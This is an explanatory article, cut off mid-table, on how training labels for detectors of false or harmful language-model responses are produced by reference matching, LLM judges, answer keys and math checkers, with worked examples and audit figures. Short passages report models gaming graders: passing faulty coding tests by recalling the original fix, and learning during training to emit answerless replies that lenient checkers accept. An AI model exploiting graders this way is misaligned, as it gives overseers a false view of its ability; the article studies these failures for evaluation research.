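# Labelling model responses as good or bad to train classifiers: reference answers, multiple-choice distractors and automatic graders

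## What is being labelled, and where do the labels come from?

Some of the text that language models write is false, harmful or dishonest. A detector is a classifier that scores how likely a model's response is to be bad. A developer can use the score to warn the reader, withhold the response or count how often the model fails. Some detectors use only the text. Others, called probes, are small classifiers, often linear, that use the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes as it reads or writes each word.

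Engineers train a classifier on examples, each made up of a question, a response and a label of good or bad, so that its scores reproduce the labels. The labels are the classifier's only source of information about what "bad" means, so if they are wrong, it learns a wrong definition. If the test examples were labelled in the same way, the classifier's reported score will not reveal the mistake.

The definition of a good or bad response depends on the task. Work on hallucination, which means fluent output that is false or unsupported, needs labels for factual error. Lie detection needs labels for whether a model's statement contradicted its own information. Harmfulness labels have no correct answer to check against. Most of the evidence comes from work on hallucination, where researchers can start from large question sets with stored answers.

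People could assign all the labels, but they are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built a set of 3,224 answers to check against source documents that average about 9,300 characters. Their 18 annotators had two rounds of training, after which a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time, so the team collected up to six labels per sample. Short trivia answers are easier to label, but Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, stopped at 900 hand-labelled answers because of a limited annotation budget. Training sets often contain several thousand examples, and researchers usually want a new one for every model they study.

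### Two separate choices

Building such a dataset involves two separate choices: where the responses come from and how each one is labelled. A supplied response comes from a dataset or another writer, and the studied model only reads it. A sampled response is generated by the studied model. The label may be known by construction, because someone wrote the response to be right or wrong. It can also come from a fixed rule that compares the response with a reference answer, the answer that the dataset stores as correct, or from a grader. The grader is either a person or a judge, which is a language model prompted to grade responses.

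| | Label known by construction | Label from a fixed rule and a reference answer | Label from a judge or a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied response | The stored answer is good and a ready-made wrong answer is bad | Another model's answers, matched to the stored answer | Ready-made statements that people check |
| Sampled response | The model gets an instruction to lie, and its answers count as bad | The model's own answers, matched to the stored answer | The model's own answers, graded one by one |

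People confuse the two choices because they usually go together in practice. Supplied text usually comes with a label, while sampled text has to be labelled afterwards. So ready-made wrong answers nearly always mean supplied text, and reference matching and grading nearly always mean sampled text. A judge is often given the reference answer too, but unlike a matching rule, it assesses meaning and can draw on facts that the reference omits.

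The less common cells are also used. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) compares a model that answers a factual question directly with the same model instructed to tell a lie first. The text is sampled, but the label comes from the instruction. Chen and colleagues point out that such labels can be wrong, because a model may fail to produce the error it was told to produce, and its supposedly good answers may contain errors. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) mixes both text sources in one training set. For each question, it takes nine sampled answers, scored by their similarity to the reference, and adds the reference itself with the top score of 10. The reference therefore differs from the sampled answers in authorship as well as quality, and a classifier could learn either difference.

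### One question, three datasets

A dataset might store the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with the answer "Canberra". A multiple-choice version would also include distractors, which are wrong options written to accompany the correct one, such as "Sydney". These ready-made answers give two training examples, with "Canberra" labelled good and "Sydney" labelled bad.

The other two methods need answers from the studied model. Suppose it answers six times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and gives the responses below, which are invented for this example. The matching rule marks a response good if it contains the word "Canberra". The judge column shows the labels a judge would give if it followed the instructions in *CrossHallu* (2026) without mistakes. Under those instructions, the judge accepts any paraphrase of the reference, marks a partly correct answer as bad if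 it contains a clear factual error, and never marks an expression of uncertainty as bad.

| Sampled response | Matching rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | good | good |
| "The capital is Canberra, where Parliament has sat since 1927." | good | good |
| "Canberra, founded in 1788." | good | bad |
| "Sydney is the capital; Canberra is a smaller inland city." | good | bad |
| "Sydney." | bad | bad |
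| "I don't know." | bad | good |

The two columns differ on half of the responses, though the text is identical. The reference gives no dates, so the judge needs other knowledge to reject the third response for its wrong year, 1788. The label for the last response depends more on policy than on fact. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) excludes refusals from its data. In *CHORD* (2026), the judge first puts abstentions in a separate category, and the researchers then reduce the categories to two labels.

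Different matching rules can also label the same response differently. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) counts an answer to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, as correct if its word overlap with the reference scores above 50 out of 100. The true sentence about Parliament shares one word with the reference and adds eight others, so it would score 20 and be labelled bad. For three other question sets, the paper uses a judge that decides whether the response means the same as a reference.

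The datasets differ in wording even before they are labelled. The ready-made pair consists of two bare city names, so only the city changes. The sampled responses are sentences with asides, hedges and stray dates, much like the text a deployed detector will process, and their correctness can vary together with length, confidence and phrasing.

A distractor supplies a bad answer even if the studied model would never make that mistake. With sampling, a capable model will probably answer "Canberra" all six times, leaving no bad example for this question, so the bad responses in a sampled dataset come from questions that are hard for the model. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. This gives roughly equal numbers of good and bad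 answers to the same question, but it discards the questions that the model reliably gets right or wrong. Without such a filter, the balance depends on the questions. In the hand-labelled set of Valjakka and colleagues, 72% of the answers to HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, were bad, compared with 30% for the trivia questions of TriviaQA.

The ready-made pair needs no computation beyond reading the dataset. The sampled set needs six generations. Matching then takes almost no computation, while a judge adds six more model calls. The sampled set must also be generated and labelled again for each new model, because different models make different mistakes.

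### Measuring a detector and measuring a label

In this field a "positive" is a bad response, so a false positive is a good response flagged as bad, and a false negative is a bad response that the detector misses. Suppose a detector scores ten responses. The four bad ones receive 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six good ones receive 0.7, 0.55, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags three bad responses and two good ones, so there are two false positives and one false negative. Precision, the share of flagged responses that are bad, is 3/5 or 0.6. Recall, the share of bad responses that are flagged, is 3/4 or 0.75. If the threshold is raised to 0.75, precision rises to 1 and recall falls to 0.5.

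AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad response scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. Four bad and six good responses make 24 pairs, and the bad response has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875.

To compare two labellers, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce. Say two people label 100 responses and each calls 40 of them bad. They agree on 30 bad and 50 good ones, an observed agreement $p_o$ of 0.80. Two people who labelled at random at those rates would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 of the responses, the expected agreement $p_e$. Then

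$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58.$$

In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the two human annotators had a kappa of 0.808 on the 300 answers they both labelled. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Kappa does not show whether a judge mostly marks good answers as bad or bad answers as good. In the same study, two judges labelled the same 300 answers from Mistral-7B, and their labels were compared with human labels. GPT-5-mini, prompted to count anything the reference does not support as a hallucination, marked 117 good answers as bad and 2 bad answers as good. Llama-3-8B, prompted to judge factual correctness, marked 2 good answers as bad and 117 bad answers as good. Each judge made 119 errors, and their kappas were close, at 0.19 and 0.22. A detector trained on GPT-5-mini's labels would learn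 to flag far too many answers, while one trained on Llama-3-8B's would learn to miss most errors.

Errors of this sort are systematic, meaning that they lean towards one label or are more common on some kinds of response than on others. Random errors are equally likely on any response. Chen and colleagues simulated random errors by flipping 15% of the labels at random, and systematic ones by restoring the votes of annotators who had disagreed with the final label. They suspect that such votes cluster on borderline responses. Systematic errors give a classifier a pattern to learn, which random errors do not. If a judge marks every answer with an extra detail as bad, for example, long answers collect bad labels, and a detector can reproduce those labels by measuring length. Training on more data from the same judge would reinforce its reliance on length.

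### How the three methods arose

Research on truth probes began with the ready-made approach, partly because researchers wanted to know whether a model's activations distinguish true from false sentences at all, and they needed text whose truth was beyond dispute. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 statements on six topics. For five topics, they filled sentence templates from tables of facts and made false versions by using the value from another row chosen at random, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. For the sixth, ChatGPT wrote scientific facts and their opposites, two people checked them, and the researchers dropped 48 that either person questioned. The model being studied read one statement at a time, and a small neural network learned to predict true or false from its activations. On topics absent from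 the network's training data, its predictions were right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the model studied.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used even simpler templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and added negated versions because earlier probes had failed on statements containing "not". *Truth is Universal* (2024) notes that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had learned only from affirmative sentences.

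*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) offered more natural material. Its 817 questions invite popular misconceptions, and each has several true and false answers that also serve as multiple-choice options. Lin and colleagues built it to test models, but Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used it to train linear probes. They rearranged it into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false, and trained each probe on a single attention head, a small component of the model LLaMA-7B. The best probe classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly.

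Researchers began grading sampled answers over the same period. In TruthfulQA, people scored the models' free-form answers. Because this was costly, Lin and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3 to do it, using about 6,900 author-written answers and about 15,500 model-generated answers that people had labelled. By 2024 there was a standard method for building a dataset of sampled answers, which Orgad and colleagues set out formally. The researcher puts each question to the model under study, compares its response with the stored answer, and keeps the question, the response and the label.

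The change came partly from dissatisfaction with the older data. Servedio and colleagues objected that a language model would be unlikely to write false statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". They reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's result, an average accuracy of about 83% at the middle layer of Llama 2-7b, and then trained and tested the same kind of probe on the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions, with GPT-4o mini as judge. Accuracy at that layer fell to about 59%. The change from supplied to sampled text doesn't account for the whole fall, since the questions were different and the selection rule had removed the ones the model found easy. But the result suggested that the early figures were a poor guide to performance on a model's own mistakes.

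Current benchmarks tend to combine the methods. *OpenHalDet* (2026) gives the judge a list of acceptable answers and a list of "known traps", which are incorrect answers already in the dataset. A wrong answer such as "Sydney", once used as a training example, is now a hint for the judge. The benchmark's documentation describes the labels as consistent and scalable rather than human-certified, and as subject to the limits of both the judge and the reference answers.

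## What goes wrong when answers are compared with a reference answer?

A label based on a reference answer can be wrong because of a flaw in the comparison or in the reference itself. The comparison may be a literal match of two strings, a similarity score or a judge that reads both texts. Most of these methods are more prone to one kind of error, either marking good answers as bad or bad answers as good, and which kind can change with the similarity threshold or the judge's instructions.

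### The comparison rules

Exact match is the strictest rule. It marks a response good only if it is identical to the reference, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. If the reference is "Canberra", the response "Canberra." passes but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" fails. The rule works for models that answer in a word or two, but chat models usually write sentences. The looser rule from the earlier example, which accepts any response that contains the reference, would pass such sentences, but it would also pass wrong answers that mention Canberra.

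ROUGE-L gives partial credit for shared wording. It comes from a 2004 software package for scoring summaries. The program finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. Suppose the response has $n$ words, the reference has $m$, and the longest common subsequence has $\ell$. Precision $P$ is then $\ell/n$, the matched share of the response, and recall $R$ is $\ell/m$, the matched share of the reference. The usual score combines them:

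$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\ell}{n+m}.$$

A response counts as good if its score clears a threshold. In the detector evaluations that Valjakka and colleagues surveyed, the threshold was usually 0.3 or 0.5.

If the response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the reference is "Canberra", only one of the response's six words matches. Precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and the ROUGE-L score is 2/7, or about 0.29. At a threshold of 0.3, this correct answer is labelled "bad". If the reference is instead the full sentence and the model answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney", five of the six words match in order. The score is 5/6, so the wrong answer passes at either threshold. ROUGE-L gives every word the same weight, although only the city's name answers the question.

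When the reference is a single word, a correct response of $n$ words scores $2/(n+1)$. A threshold of 0.3 therefore rejects every correct response longer than five words.

Embedding similarity allows for different wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a word or a text, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. Some researchers embed the whole response and the whole reference, then measure the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. BERTScore embeds each word, pairs it with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. Either method can match "bright colours" to "vibrant hues", which ROUGE-L scores as zero because the phrases share no words. But texts on the same subject also get similar embeddings when they disagree. Sydney and Canberra are both large Australian cities that appear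 in similar sentences, so a response that names the wrong one may still score close to the reference.

A natural language inference (NLI) model is a classifier that reads a premise and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis. For labelling, the reference is the premise and the response is the hypothesis. This comparison can catch a response that says Sydney instead of Canberra, because a sentence about one city doesn't entail the same sentence about the other. It also requires everything in the response to follow from the reference. "Canberra" doesn't entail that Parliament has sat there since 1927, so a response that includes this detail fails. A reference that is only the word "Canberra" isn't a statement, so without the question it can't entail "The capital of Australia is Canberra".

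The most flexible method is to give a judge the question, the reference and the response. The definition of a bad answer in the judge's prompt determines whether the judge should use its own knowledge to check details that the reference omits.

### Faithfulness and correctness

Valjakka and colleagues wrote down the two definitions that labellers most often mix up. The notation here simplifies theirs. Let $C$ be the set of factual claims in a response. For each claim $c$, let $S(c)$ be 1 if the reference gives enough evidence for $c$, $K(c)$ be 1 if the reference contradicts $c$, and $F(c)$ be 1 if $c$ is a specific, checkable detail that is false. Each is 0 otherwise. A label of 1 means the response is bad, and a response with no claims gets 0.

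$$y_{\text{faith}} = \max_{c \in C}\,\bigl(1 - S(c)\bigr)$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = \max_{c \in C}\,\max\bigl(K(c),\,F(c)\bigr)$$

Under the faithfulness criterion, a response is bad if it makes any claim that the reference doesn't support. Under the correctness criterion, it is bad only if it contradicts the reference or gets a specific detail wrong, such as a name, date or number. For the reference "Canberra", the labels are as follows.

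| Response | Faithfulness criterion | Correctness criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | good | good |
| "Canberra, founded in 1788." | bad | bad |
| "Sydney." | bad | bad |
| "Canberra, where Parliament has sat since 1927." | bad | good |

The criteria give different results only in the last row, where a correct answer comes with a true addition. Under the same formulas, they would also differ on additions too vague to check, such as "a pleasant city", which the reference doesn't support but nobody can show to be false.

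Faithfulness is a sensible target when the reference is supposed to be complete. A summary should contain only what the source document supports, and so should an answer written from retrieved documents. But the stored answer to a trivia question, such as "Canberra", is only a few words long and isn't meant to include everything true about the subject. A researcher who uses faithfulness labels to detect false answers will therefore count true answers as errors when they add details missing from the reference.

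Choosing the other criterion does not solve this for a researcher using exact match, ROUGE-L, embeddings or NLI. These rules use no information beyond the reference, so they treat 1927 and 1788 alike. Only a person or judge with outside knowledge can apply the correctness criterion in full.

### How often the rules disagree with people

Valjakka and colleagues tested the rules against their 900 hand-labelled answers. They sampled 300 questions, about 100 each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, and collected one answer per question from each of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. One annotator labelled all 900 answers under the correctness criterion, reading the reference first and consulting outside sources when it did not settle a detail. A second annotator also labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed on 271 (the kappa of 0.81 given earlier). The first annotator labelled 401 answers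 bad and 499 good.

The NLI rule did worst. With an 11-billion-parameter model and the usual cut-off, an entailment probability of 0.5, it marked 468 of the 499 good answers as bad and missed only 6 of the bad ones. Its kappa with the annotator was between 0.03 and 0.05 on the three models' answers, barely better than chance. The best cut-off in hindsight was 0.01, the lowest nonzero value the team tried, and it raised kappa only to between 0.22 and 0.40.

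ROUGE-L mostly erred the other way, missing 195 of the 401 bad answers and wrongly flagging 63 of the good ones, with kappas from 0.35 to 0.47. The team chose its thresholds to fit the human labels, separately for each answering model, and tested each threshold on answers left out of the fitting. These thresholds lay between 0.03 and 0.10, far below the 0.3 or 0.5 used in published evaluations.

The thresholds are low because a TruthfulQA-style answer can run to 50 words, while a trivia reference may be a single word. For a question about J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, the reference might be "The Catcher in the Rye". A correct 50-word answer contains all five words in order and scores 10/55, or about 0.18. A wrong answer of the same length will probably still contain "the", "in" and "the" in that order, which gives it 6/55, or about 0.11. A threshold of 0.3 labels both answers bad, and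 a threshold of 0.07 labels both good. A threshold of 0.15 would separate them, but it would also label a correct 50-word answer to the question about Australia's capital bad, because that answer scores 2/51, or about 0.04.

So no single threshold suits every question. Fitting one to human labels lowers it until most of the long correct answers pass, but many wrong answers then pass too because they share common words, or words copied from the question, with the reference answer. Keeping it at 0.3 rejects the long correct answers. Whether the errors in ROUGE-L labels are mostly false positives or mostly false negatives therefore depends on the threshold and on how long the model's answers are. Mistral-7B wrote longer answers, and its fitted threshold was the lowest of the three. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) examines how such labels affect the published scores of detectors.

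BERTScore performed about as well as ROUGE-L, with kappas between 0.32 and 0.49. Its errors had no consistent direction, as it flagged too many of Gemma-2-9B's answers as wrong but tended slightly to miss errors in Mistral-7B's.

The team then gave the same answers to seven judges under two prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, a hallucination was any claim that the reference contradicted or did not support, and judges were not allowed to use external knowledge. The correctness prompt counted only contradictions and false specific details, and information missing from the reference did not count as a contradiction. The table gives each judge's kappa with the human annotator, first for the faithfulness prompt and then for the correctness prompt.

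| Judge | Llama-3-8B's answers | Gemma-2-9B's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 → 0.78 | 0.24 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.39 → 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.46 → 0.62 | 0.38 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.48 | 0.38 → 0.61 | 0.21 → 0.43 |
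| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.23 → 0.47 | 0.28 → 0.22 |

GPT-5.4 shows the largest effect. Under the faithfulness prompt, it marked 144 of Mistral-7B's 147 good answers as bad and missed none of the bad ones. Under the correctness prompt, it marked 40 good answers as bad and missed 17 bad ones. GPT-5.4 was one of the two strongest judges, yet its labels for Mistral-7B's answers under the faithfulness prompt were about as poor as those of the NLI rule.

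Claude Opus 4.7's results hardly changed. Under the faithfulness prompt it wrongly flagged only 28 of the same 147 answers, although a literal reading of the instructions would rule out almost any addition. It probably read them loosely, but the experiments don't establish why. If so, GPT-5.4 did badly because it followed a poorly chosen instruction more closely, and researchers can't assume that a more capable judge will compensate for a mistake in the prompt.

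Llama-3-8B got worse at grading two of the three sets of answers when the team switched to the correctness prompt. Among its own answers, it missed 85 bad ones, up from 36. It had passed a check on six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, so it could apply the rule to easy examples. With real answers, it seems to have missed false details because it lacked the relevant knowledge or did not check details closely enough.

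The correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have explained the gains. To separate these effects, the team wrote a short correctness prompt and a structured faithfulness prompt, and ran all four versions with GPT-5-mini. Over the 900 answers, the faithfulness prompts had kappas of 0.41 (short) and 0.31 (structured), and the correctness prompts had kappas of 0.71 (short) and 0.74 (structured). Changing the definition from faithfulness to correctness accounted for nearly all of the improvement. An even longer correctness prompt, with extra rules for awkward cases, brought no consistent gain.

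A further experiment tested whether the additions themselves cause the false positives. The team took 140 answers that both annotators had marked good and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each one down to its core answer without changing the remaining words. Human auditors rejected two of the cuts, which left 138 pairs, and the average length fell from 48 words to 16. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 52.9% of the original answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. One answer whose label changed from bad to good had correctly placed the River Yarra in Melbourne and then added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria.

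Removing the additions changed 45 answers from bad to good and 4 from good to bad. This is good evidence that true additions cause a large part of the problem, because the answer and the judge otherwise stayed the same. The remaining 23.2% must have other causes.

The correctness prompt doesn't remove the influence of length either. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers with at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), but on 18–19% of complete answers with 96 or more. Longer answers contain more claims, so a judge has more chances to overlook a false one or reject a true one. The remaining label noise is therefore feature-dependent, since it is more common on long answers than on short ones.

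These figures rest mainly on one person's labels. The second annotator disagreed with about one label in ten on the shared answers, and agreement on TruthfulQA was lower, at a kappa of 0.69. Some of the errors counted against the best judges may be the annotator's, since their kappas of up to 0.78 are close to the human figure of 0.81. The annotators also didn't record how often they had to look beyond the reference. The answering models were small by current standards, all the questions were in English, and 258 of the answers were cut off by a length limit. Larger models may add more detail or make subtler mistakes, so the exact rates may not apply to them. The gap between the two prompts is harder to dismiss, because it appears for six of the seven judges on every set of answers.

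### Wrong answer keys and tests

Even a perfect comparison gives a wrong label if the stored answer is wrong. This is a serious problem for difficult questions, which few people can check. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the set, reported on its project page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which together made up 42% of the set.

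The changelog doesn't separate wrong stored answers from faulty problem statements, but both affect labels similarly. A correct response doesn't match the faulty key, so it is labelled "bad". A wrong response passes only if it matches the faulty key, which is unlikely when the answer is a long number or a complicated expression. Errors in a key therefore produce mostly false positives, meaning correct responses labelled "bad", and they affect strong models most because these reach the right answer more often. Sampling more responses to the same question doesn't help, since every response is compared with the same faulty key.

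In programming, tests replace the stored answer. SWE-bench is a benchmark built from bug reports and feature requests in public Python projects. A model reads a report or request, changes the code, and passes if hidden tests succeed. The tests come from the change that the project's own programmers made, so another solution that works equally well may fail them.

OpenAI had already tried to clean up this benchmark in 2024, when it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

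Working code gets labelled as bad when the tests require particular implementation details, as they did in 35.5% of the audited problems. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so any solution that gives the function another name fails before the tests can run. The same mislabelling happens when the tests check for features that the description left out, as they did in another 18.8% of the problems. One set of tests came from a change that fixed three bugs, but the model received a description of only one.

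The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model struggled with, so it overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, though the 362 problems outside this group may also contain faults. The concentration matters more for a detector than the average does, because bad labels come mainly from problems that models fail, and more than half of the problems in that group were faulty.

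A model can pass a faulty test if it remembers the original solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an option named `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly mention, and the model's reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced it. On such tasks, the good label separates models that have seen the fix from models that haven't, even if they program equally well.

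OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks for review. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set), while panels of five engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither count includes faults the filter missed. A commenter on the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had audited the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

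OpenAI's audit also found tests that checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Using these tests as graders can label incomplete solutions as good. A developer won't find these errors by rereading the failures, because the mislabelled solutions passed.

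### Checkers for mathematical answers

Mathematical answers seem easier to compare than sentences because two expressions are either equal or not. Developers rely on this in reinforcement learning, where a model is trained with a reward for each answer that a program accepts. The program, usually called a verifier or checker, extracts the final answer and uses handwritten rules to check whether it equals the reference answer. Its results can also be used as labels for a detector.

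Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the errors of three widely used checkers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets and collected 8,000 responses from several models. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the stored answer, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on 1,000 examples (kappa 0.93). They tested the checkers on the responses of one strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and 22% on one of the harder sets.

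A fixed rule accepts an equivalent answer only if its programmer anticipated that form. Huang and colleagues give the examples of 0.5π for 90°, and 180 minutes for 3 hours. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a probability problem whose stored answer was 448/15625. A model gave the exact decimal, 0.028672, and the rule rejected it because it was not a fraction. Of 500 answers in that test, the rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none.

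Huang and colleagues found that the checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers when the answering model was stronger, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers, which can be written in more ways. The problem is worse outside mathematics, and one of the checkers accepted only 47% of the correct answers to a set of general science questions. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that a rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of 50,000 answers from various subjects that Gemini-2.0-Flash had judged correct. This figure measures agreement with Gemini, which may have accepted some wrong answers, so it isn't an error rate. Disagreement was greatest for lists and free text, where a formatting rule is least suitable.

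A language model can replace the rule, but it tends to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. On the same 500 mathematics answers, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* found that a language-model checker wrongly accepted 168 and wrongly rejected 81, so about half of its labels were wrong. This result is extreme, but *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of studies of checker errors, also concludes that model-based checkers lean towards accepting, with exceptions. One exception, AceMath-7B-RM, wrongly accepted only 2.0% of the bad responses in its test, which were artificially corrupted, but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones.

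Some grading models also accept responses that contain no answer. *Checking the Checkers* cites tests in which the response was only a single symbol or a stock phrase that introduces reasoning. Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. This is dangerous in reinforcement learning, because the model being trained can learn to produce them. The risk is smaller when labelling ordinary responses, though one cut off by a length limit soon after its opening might still be labelled good.

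Combining the methods reduces errors. Huang and colleagues ran a rule-based checker first and passed only the responses it rejected to a small language model. The checker is nearly always right when it accepts an answer, so only its rejections need a second check. The share of correct answers accepted rose by about three percentage points, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still correct.

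All of these checkers check the final answer, but a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the ways this happens. A model may compute x = −5 where the correct value is 5, and still get the right answer because the question asks for the absolute value. It may rely on an unproven assumption that happens to be true. It may also suddenly produce the correct expression after a series of invalid ones, which the paper calls a "miracle step".

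People don't fully agree on which of these solutions are bad. For *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), human reviewers read solutions line by line and rejected those that skipped essential steps or misused a concept, but they were allowed to ignore minor errors that didn't affect the result. They might have accepted the slip over −5, which the other paper counts as a fault. The good label on such a solution is correct if the detector is meant to find wrong final answers, but it is a false negative if the detector is meant to find unsound reasoning. In that case, someone has to read the working to correct the label.

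## When can a language model grade responses without an answer key?

Many questions have no reference answer, either because nobody has written one or because no single answer is correct. A developer can still use a language model as a judge to grade the responses. The judge can rely only on what it learned in training, so its labels tend to be reliable on questions it could have answered itself and unreliable on the rest.

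### From a prompt to a label

A grading prompt contains the question, the response and a definition of a bad response, sometimes written as a rubric (a list of criteria to check). *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical prompt. The judge must identify any mistakes, explain its assessment and end with "Correct" or "Incorrect" in double square brackets, where a short program can find it. The team ran each judgment five times and took the majority verdict.

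Some judge outputs contain no readable verdict. Krumdick and colleagues excluded one small model, Gemma 2 2B, as a judge because it followed the required format too rarely. Counting unreadable verdicts as "bad" would label responses bad because of the judge's formatting. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) deals with a similar problem in multiple-choice answers. When the program can't find the chosen letter, a judge looks for it, and the researchers exclude any answer that remains unclear. They also record which method produced each verdict.

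Other prompts ask for a rating, which the researcher turns into two labels with a cut-off. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate the same responses ten times each, with some randomness in the judges' output. The most consistent judges gave their most common score 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%. Scores also bunched near the top of the scale. Two of the larger judges averaged between 7 and 8 out of 10 even on responses the dataset marks as the worse of a pair. A cut-off of 5 would therefore label most of these responses good, and at a cut-off of 8, small random changes would flip the label most often.

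The randomness is easy to remove. Instead of sampling one rating, the researcher reads the probability $p(n)$ that the judge assigns to each rating $n$ and computes the average:

$$S = \sum_{n=1}^{10} n \, p(n).$$

If a judge model assigns probabilities of 0.3 to a rating of 7, 0.6 to 8 and 0.1 to 9, the score is their weighted average, 7.8, on every run. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, such scores ranked pairs of responses as accurately as ordinary ratings or slightly better. But a judge that lacks the fact needed to spot an error will give the false response a high score every time.

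### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick and colleagues measured how far a judge's labels depend on its ability to answer the question. Financial professionals wrote 80 conversations of two questions each, with worked answers. Each question and answer took about an hour to write, clean up and verify. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease, with payments of \$3,000, \$9,000 and \$9,000, affects a company's accounts after nine months. The expense is nine-twelfths of the average annual payment of \$10,500, or \$7,875. A response that gives \$3,000, the amount paid so far, would look reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the accounting rule.

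The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark with reference answers written by GPT-4. Fifteen of those answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning, so the team corrected them first. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

Six models answered all 200 questions. Three annotators graded each of the 1,200 responses with the reference answer in view, marking a response incorrect if any part was wrong. All three agreed on 54% of the responses. The team dropped the 14% that had no clear majority for either label, which left 1,036 for this test. The resulting dataset is called VERDICTS.

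Five of the six models also served as judges. The table shows each judge's kappa with the experts, separately for questions the judge had answered correctly and questions it had got wrong.

| Judge | No reference, judge had been right | No reference, judge had been wrong | Expert reference, judge had been right | Expert reference, judge had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
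| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
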